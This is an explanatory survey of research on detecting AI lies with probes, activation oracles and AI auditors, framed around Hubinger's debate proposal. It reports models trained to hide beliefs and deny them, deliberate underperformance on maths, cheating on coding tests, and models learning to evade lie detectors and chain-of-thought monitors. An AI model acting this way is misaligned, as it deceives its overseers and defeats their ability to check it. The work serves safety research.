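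A third option is to train a belief into a model and then train the model to lie about it. Smith and colleagues were optimistic about this at first, but they now think checking whether the model acquired the belief is about as hard as checking any other belief, and harder once the model has learned not to admit to it. They see more promise in beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says.

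Researchers could instead study deception in realistic settings, for instance when a model runs programs and its actions may contradict its words. Smith and colleagues expect labelling to be at least as difficult there, since realistic settings allow more innocent explanations. Current models also may not deceive strategically in such settings. Finally, researchers could train a detector on simple lies and hope it also works on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but nobody can confirm this without the missing examples of strategic lies, and developers would need that confirmation before taking a serious step such as halting a release.

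Even with good labels, a probe works only if lies have something in common inside the model. A chess program, for example, may often play discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. It can find each one by searching through possible moves, without any internal representation of a discovered attack. If a model's lies came about in a similar way, a probe would have no common pattern to detect.

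### Models trained to keep a secret

Cooney and colleagues tried to address these objections by training models whose hidden beliefs they could check. They first examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A companion post, also called *Did you lie?*, explains that the creators of these models had generally checked only that the behaviour appeared, because most had built them to test audits. Some earlier results, both good and bad, may therefore come from models that weren't lying.

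To make their own models, Cooney and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing a secret and collected replies from a model that followed it. They had another model make small corrections to these replies, then trained the original model on them without the prompt. This produced 13 models based on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some invent academic citations, and others deliberately do badly at mathematics when the question is in English.

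One of them believes that the user is a woman and hides this. When a user asks it to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes *contente*, the feminine form. When the user asks what gender it thinks they are, it reasons that it knows but should deny it, and replies that it has no information about this. The translation is good evidence of the belief because the model uses the belief in a task unrelated to the denial. For comparison, the researchers also asked about things the model wasn't hiding, such as whether it knew the user's age.

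They compared four detectors on these models and on models that were only prompted to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Three of the detectors used activations or the probabilities the model gave to its words. On prompted lies, their median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85 for the Qwen models before the extra training. Across 31 models of different sizes, prompted lies tended to be easier to detect in more capable models.

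On the models trained to lie, the two earlier detectors of this type dropped to scores of 0.50 and 0.52. The third, a new probe that reads the model's activations after someone asks whether it lied, still scored 0.65. If the probe was equally accurate on lies and honest replies, and one reply in 1,000 was a lie, about one in 540 of the replies it flagged would be a lie.

The fourth detector, a language model that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82. Cooney and colleagues point out that their method favours this detector, because they used the chain of thought to confirm that the models held the beliefs. They consider some circularity unavoidable, since researchers can show that a model is lying only if the lie is detectable in at least one setting. Their test models will therefore always leave out the best-hidden lies.

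Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors might still serve as one clue among several in an audit, but they think current methods are far from supporting a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a certain goal". A debate in which an exposed lie means immediate defeat would need evidence closer to that standard. Their models also weren't trained to defeat the detectors, whereas models trained in debates with inspection might be.

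### AI auditors that inspect other models

Debaters in Hubinger's proposal would do the inspecting themselves and have to work out what to look for. The closest tests of this use AI auditors, which question a model and can use interpretability tools on it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback or favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. Many had confessed readily before this, which suggests that they knew something about their own behaviour.

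The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated one model at a time and then named ten behaviours the model might have. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. These success rates are probably higher than a debater's would be, because a debater couldn't expect a judge to accept ten accusations when only one had to be true.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which did not read activations. With this tool, a helper model wrote the openings of many texts, and the audited model continued them outside its usual chat format, where it was more likely to reveal what it had learned.

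Tools that read or alter activations helped the auditor with some models but not others. They raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it and had received the milder training against confessing. They made little difference when models had learned from example conversations. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models with explicit penalties for confessing, the auditor did almost four percentage points worse with these tools than without.

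One of the tools shifts a model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. It cut the auditor's success to 22.3%, partly because models often confessed to faults they didn't have. In a debate, Alice could use this tool to get a confession from a copy of Bob and show it to the judge. The confession would look like excellent evidence even if Bob were innocent.

The auditor also sometimes failed to form the right hypothesis from accurate evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A tool correctly found activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

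### Reading activations in plain language

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about a model's activations, which makes it the tool most like one debater questioning another's thoughts. It can be very useful when a secret is unusual. In *AuditBench*, the auditor recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. But two text-only tools did slightly better, with 15 of 16 each.

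In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) expect that a capable auditor with a range of tools would make deception difficult to hide. They also report that current tools such as activation oracles haven't clearly helped AI auditors in practice. That finding comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which studied how well such tools explain a model's ordinary behaviour, not whether they catch lies.

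Researchers looked for odd behaviour that nobody had trained into a model. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program that picks random numbers. In 26 of 30 attempts, it said the results would be between 2 and 9, when they could be as high as 11. When the researchers changed two names in the program from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the old names had apparently caused it.

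Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 conversations like this one and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. Opus could use an activation oracle or one of two other tools that read activations. None of the tools improved on the predictions it made from the conversation alone. The result was the same for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they rarely showed that the feature had caused the behaviour. One tool's output explicitly stated this connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Opus had to guess causes from concepts that appeared close together, and the tools misled it about as much as they helped.

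Karvonen and colleagues think the tools did better in earlier audits because a secret added by narrow training stands out. For example, if a model is hiding a particular word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour develops more gradually.

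The passport dispute contains both kinds of problem. If "eight weeks" is active inside Bob but never appears in the debate, an oracle has a good chance of finding it, just as it might find a secret word. To show that Bob is arguing for Bali because of some hidden aim, Alice would have to establish what caused his argument, and the tools did not help with that.

Alice could instead run an experiment in which a copy of Bob argues again with one detail of his instructions changed. The judge could then compare the two arguments without interpreting any activations. Each of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations involved five to 15 experiments and cost one or two dollars. The experiment works only if Alice can find a detail that matters. If Bob behaves well because he suspects a test, there may be no single phrase she can change to show it.

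Alice may also gain less than expected from being Bob's copy. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's, using the same kind of data for both tasks. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. The models made these predictions from text, so the test leaves open whether a copy would be better at reading activations.

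Activation oracles also give invented and vague answers, which Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list among the oracles' main problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Improvements in training increased the oracles' abilities only marginally. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) tested four oracles on finding a secret word, and they were right between 17% and 65% of the time. Current oracles also lack a reliable measure of confidence, so a judge couldn't easily tell which answers to trust.

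Training an oracle on the model it will inspect can make the oracle worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that were trained on the activations of models keeping a word secret and learned not to report that word. An oracle may therefore find nothing even when the information is in the activations. A judge could check for this by having Alice use her tools to look for something that Bob is known to represent.

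None of these studies had debaters read each other's activations. Smith and colleagues mention that debaters could use deception detectors but don't test this. The AI auditors had no opponent to dispute their findings, and in *AuditBench* a language model that had been given the right answer scored them. The studies also didn't measure how often a debater could persuade a judge with a true accusation or with a false one.

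## Training models against a lie detector

Tests on a fixed model show how well a detector works when the model has not been trained against it. In Hubinger's version of debate, training rewards a debater for not getting caught, whether it lies less or hides its lies better, so the detector has to keep working throughout that training.

### How many lies the check has to catch

Suppose a debater who lies wins 70% of debates when the lie goes undetected and always loses when it is detected, while an honest debater wins 55% against the same opponents. If the check detects a share c of lies, the liar wins 0.70 × (1 − c) of its debates. This equals 0.55 when c is about 0.21, so lying wins more debates than honesty unless the check detects at least about 21% of lies.

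False alarms make honesty less rewarding. If the check wrongly flags 5% of honest debaters, and they lose as a result, honesty wins only 0.55 × 0.95, or about 52%, of debates. Lying then pays until the check catches about 25% of lies. In general, the break-even rate is

c = 1 − (1 − f) × h/u,

where h is the win rate of honest debaters, u is the win rate of undetected liars and f is the false alarm rate.

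A lie counts as caught here only if the opponent finds it and convinces the judge. If the judge believes half of all true accusations, the opponent has to find about 43% of lies to reach a catch rate of 21%.

The break-even rate also depends on how often a debater can win without lying. A debater assigned the wrong answer might win only 10% of debates by sticking to true statements. Lying would then be the better strategy until the check caught about 86% of lies. If the debater could never win honestly, lying would be the better strategy unless the check caught every lie.

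Probes catch far more than the break-even rate of 21% when lies resemble their training examples. However, the catch rate is an average over the lies a debater currently tells, and training changes which lies it tells. Suppose the check catches 60% of a common kind of lie, which makes up 90 of every 100 lies, and 5% of a rare kind, which makes up the other ten. The average catch rate is 54.5%, well above break-even. Training discourages the common lies, which win 28% of debates, and encourages the rare ones, which win 66.5%, more than honesty does. If the debater ends up telling only the rare kind, the catch rate falls to 5%.

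Alarms would fall from about 55 per 100 lies to five, and developers who monitored the number of alarms could easily think the model had become much more honest when it had not. Honesty is the best strategy only if the check reaches the break-even rate on every kind of lie that the debater could discover in training.

### An experiment with a detector in training

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained language models under this kind of incentive. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, the model runs an entertainment app that has recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive reply is that nothing has. Cundy and Gleave count a reply as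 deceptive only if it contradicts something earlier in the conversation, so the model always has access to the correct information.

Cundy and Gleave imagined two groups of raters. Cheap raters prefer the deceptive replies because they don't notice the deception, while expensive raters recognise and reject them. Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to decide which of the remaining replies the expensive raters would review. In place of real raters, they used a fixed rule that gave an undetected lie 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting preferences.

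With these scores, a lie earns 2 − 3c points on average, where c is the fraction of lies the detector catches, and the truth earns 1. Lying should therefore earn less than telling the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies. In one run, the detector caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, a rate at which a lie would earn 0.29 points on average. After training, the model still lied in 93% of its replies, and almost all of its replies scored below the detector's threshold.

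Other runs produced mostly honest models. The results after training come from 100 test questions per model, so the smaller percentages are approximate.

| How the model learned | Share of lies in the dataset that the detector caught | Share of the model's replies that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | No detector | 22% |
| From new replies it wrote during training | 57% | 93% |
| From new replies it wrote during training | 95% | 8% |
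| From the prepared pairs of replies | 82% | 15% |

How often the model lied depended heavily on how it was trained. When it wrote several new replies to each question and training reinforced the best-scoring ones, it could learn which lies the detector missed. It then lied in more than 85% of replies once the detector's catch rate fell below roughly 70%. When it learned only from the prepared pairs, it got no feedback on its own lies, and its rate of lying stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates.

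The researchers could also penalise the model for moving away from an earlier, mostly honest version of itself. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one left the model telling undetected lies in about 90% of replies. The penalty made much less difference when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

A good detector may have worked partly because it left few undetected lies in the dataset for the scoring model to learn from. In the runs where the trained model wrote new replies, this second model scored them after learning to predict the raters' preferences. Cundy and Gleave also tried a version of the scoring model that had learned from the exact scores, which generally led to more lying at the same catch rate. The trained model then lied about 90% of the time when the detector caught 70% of lies, and close to 25% when it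 caught 88%. They worry that larger models will need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses, though they found no clear trend among models with one, three and eight billion parameters.

### How close the experiment is to debate

Debaters trained by self-play learn from statements they have just written, just as the models that evaded the detector did. Developers could train on prepared arguments instead, but would lose the repeated play that is supposed to make debaters strong. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that a strong penalty for change is practical for the most advanced models, because developers are using ever weaker penalties when they train models to reason.

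They advise using detectors that catch more than 90% of the relevant lies. Their probe could do this because they had trained it on the same kind of lies it had to detect. Even then, catching more than 99% of the lies meant falsely flagging over 10% of honest replies. Detectors do much worse on unfamiliar lies, and debaters in training would have an incentive to find such lies.

False alarms didn't penalize honest models in the main experiment, because an expensive rater reviewed every flagged reply. Cundy and Gleave also ran a preliminary variant in which flagged replies lost points automatically. Most models were still honest when the detector caught between 80% and 90% of lies. Lying became more common again when the catch rate rose above 90%, where false alarms were frequent, though much of the increase came from one unusually bad run. Debate is more like this variant when the judge can't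 check an accusation about activations, because an honest debater can lose over a false alarm.

The detector also kept running on the original model after training had changed the model that wrote the replies. In Hubinger's proposal, Alice inspects a copy of the current Bob, so training could change the activations she reads as well as the statements he makes. The experiment doesn't show whether a detector would still work if training changed those activations.

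Random checks would avoid selecting for undetected lies. In Cundy and Gleave's example, the expensive raters review 54,600 of 120,000 replies. If developers picked that many replies at random, the raters would catch about 45% of lies of every kind, and lying would not raise a model's expected reward. Random checks get expensive when lies are rare, which is when a detector saves the most work. They also require raters who recognise every lie they review, and developers turn to debate because they don't have such raters.

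### Other uses of a probe in training

Training on a probe's output can work well when the model has an easy way to do what developers want. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are details that a model makes up, often without representing them as false. When the model had made up a detail, one probe scored its attempts to retract the detail and another scored its attempts to correct it. The complete method reduced hallucinations by 58%, but it included generating 32 candidates and keeping the best, so training accounts for only part of the reduction. The model had little to gain from keeping its mistakes, whereas Cundy and Gleave's models received twice as much reward for an undetected lie as for the truth.

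Developers can also remove flagged attempts from training without penalising the model for them. *Steering RL Training* compares penalties with removal on programming problems where a Qwen model can cheat instead of solving the task. It tests both with several monitors, including a probe. With no intervention, the model learned to cheat in every run and did so 79% of the time.

In the debate example, removing detected lies from training would not discourage lying. Undetected lies would still win 70% of their debates, compared with 55% for honesty, so training would favour them at any catch rate below 100%. A penalty discourages lying in general if the catch rate is high enough, but it also gives the model more information about which lies the check catches. Researchers' general understanding of how to use monitors effectively in training is limited, according to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based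 Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a 2026 conference paper.

### The case for using the detector as a reward

Interpretability tools could let developers reward a model for how it reaches an answer, which its output alone may not reveal. Hubinger described this idea in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an account of a leading interpretability researcher's views. In debate, developers could use such a tool to reward a debater that tells the truth to inform the judge, but not one that tells the truth because it suspects it is being tested.

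Neel Nanda, one of the researchers who questioned whether deception detectors can be evaluated yet, defends research on training with model internals in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*. He points out that all training rewards an imperfect measure of what developers want, such as human ratings, which models learn to exploit. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals, and thinks the choice depends on facts that researchers haven't yet established.

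Nanda also argues that training usually takes the easiest route to a higher reward, so a detector only has to be hard enough to evade that becoming honest is easier. This fits the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a debater told to give wrong answers began solving the problems because that earned more reward. A debater assigned to defend the wrong answer can't increase its reward so easily by becoming honest.

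Keeping a good detector out of training also leaves developers to train on weaker signals. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals correlated with good behaviour, and that some are more useful in training while others are better kept in reserve. Even developers who don't reward a model for passing a check may use the check to compare training methods. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* lists this use among the benefits of detecting misalignment, and says that more robust detectors are more useful for it.

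Some of the support for this position comes from Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in it. Its *Intentional design* sets out a plan to use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each training example. Nanda says he doesn't expect leading developers to use model internals in training soon, because doing so would be inconvenient. A commenter disagreed, estimating that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days of work.

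### The case for holding it back

If developers train a model until the detector stops finding lies, they need some other way to tell whether it has become honest. Critics in the discussion of Nanda's post consider this the central objection. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and if they train on that too, they can check its activations. Once they also train on the activations, they may have no independent check left.

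*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the difference with an example in which 10% of the models developers know how to train are aligned, meaning they have the aims their developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, so out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned would pass. If developers train models normally, discard those that fail and keep the first that passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

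If they instead penalise a model during training for failing, the post estimates that the chance stays at about 10%, because training would turn detectably misaligned models into undetectably misaligned ones. The 50% follows from the numbers, but the 10% is a judgment based on the assumption that every misaligned model that fails the test is only a small change away from one that passes. Cundy and Gleave's honest models suggest that training doesn't always find such a change, at least when the detector is accurate.

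Holding the test back is expensive because only 18 in 100 models pass. Developers would have to train between five and six on average to get one that passes, and each model they discard could be very costly. The method also works only if some of the models are aligned. According to the post, if 1% are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A reader added that training methods may succeed or fail together, in which case trying more of them would achieve little. Developers would also learn from each failure and adjust their next attempt, so there would still be some selection for passing the test, though far less than if every training step depended on it.

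Nanda replies that interpretability hasn't yet proved useful for this kind of final check. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector, so he thinks researchers may be protecting a test that doesn't work. A developer could agree with him and still want to avoid making future detectors less reliable.

Developers face the same choice over chains of thought. Cundy and Gleave describe work by Baker and others in which a monitor penalised a model when its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat. The chain of thought then changed so that the monitor no longer flagged it. OpenAI aims to hide chains of thought from the automated graders that score its models in training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's report that graders accidentally saw chains of thought during some of the training of recent models. The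 reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor.

### What Hubinger's design requires

Hubinger's design uses the interpretability check as a reward. If developers kept the interpretability tools out of training, they would have ordinary debate followed by an audit, which Hubinger thought was unlikely to catch deceptive alignment.

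In 2022, Hubinger named the property that his design needs. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* defines "robust-to-training transparency" as the ability of tools to keep giving correct answers when developers train on their output. Suppose the tools show that a model cares about gold coins, and developers train the model until the tools no longer show this. If the tools are robust, the model has really stopped caring about gold coins. Hubinger then called progress on robust tools "essentially nonexistent", even for those that only had to examine particular parts of a model.

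Debate needs more than that, because ruling out deceptive alignment means establishing that no part of the model is planning to deceive, even in situations that developers can't recreate. Hubinger expects this to be hardest when the model is already deceptive, because the tools then have to withstand the model's attempts to defeat them as well as the effects of training. He thinks the effects of training are probably easier to deal with, since training changes a model in small steps that researchers might learn to understand. They could then see whether a step had removed an unwanted aim or only exploited a flaw in the tool.

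Hubinger therefore suggests checking for a prerequisite for deception before deception can develop, much like the myopia condition he proposed for debaters. The tools would still have to be robust to training, but they might not have to work against a deceptive model. The approach fails if a model can become deceptive without the prerequisite, and Hubinger mentions that a model with a short planning horizon might still cooperate with later versions of itself.

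In debate, Alice would also keep learning to read Bob better while training changed Bob in response, much as if developers kept retraining a probe on the latest version of a model. Nanda worries more about this than about training against a fixed probe, after which developers can probably build a new probe that works. Repeated retraining makes the check more effective at first, but he expects it to eventually produce a model whose representations are hard for any such probe to read.

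Developers could let debaters use some tools and reserve others for an audit that never affects the reward. This would help only if the reserved tools kept working, and people discussing Nanda's post disagree about whether they would. One commenter expects that rewarding a model for passing one probe would also make it harder for other probes to read. Nanda thinks different kinds of tools might fail separately, so activation oracles could still work after simple probes fail. Researchers could test this by training models against one tool and measuring how much worse the others become at detecting the remaining deception.
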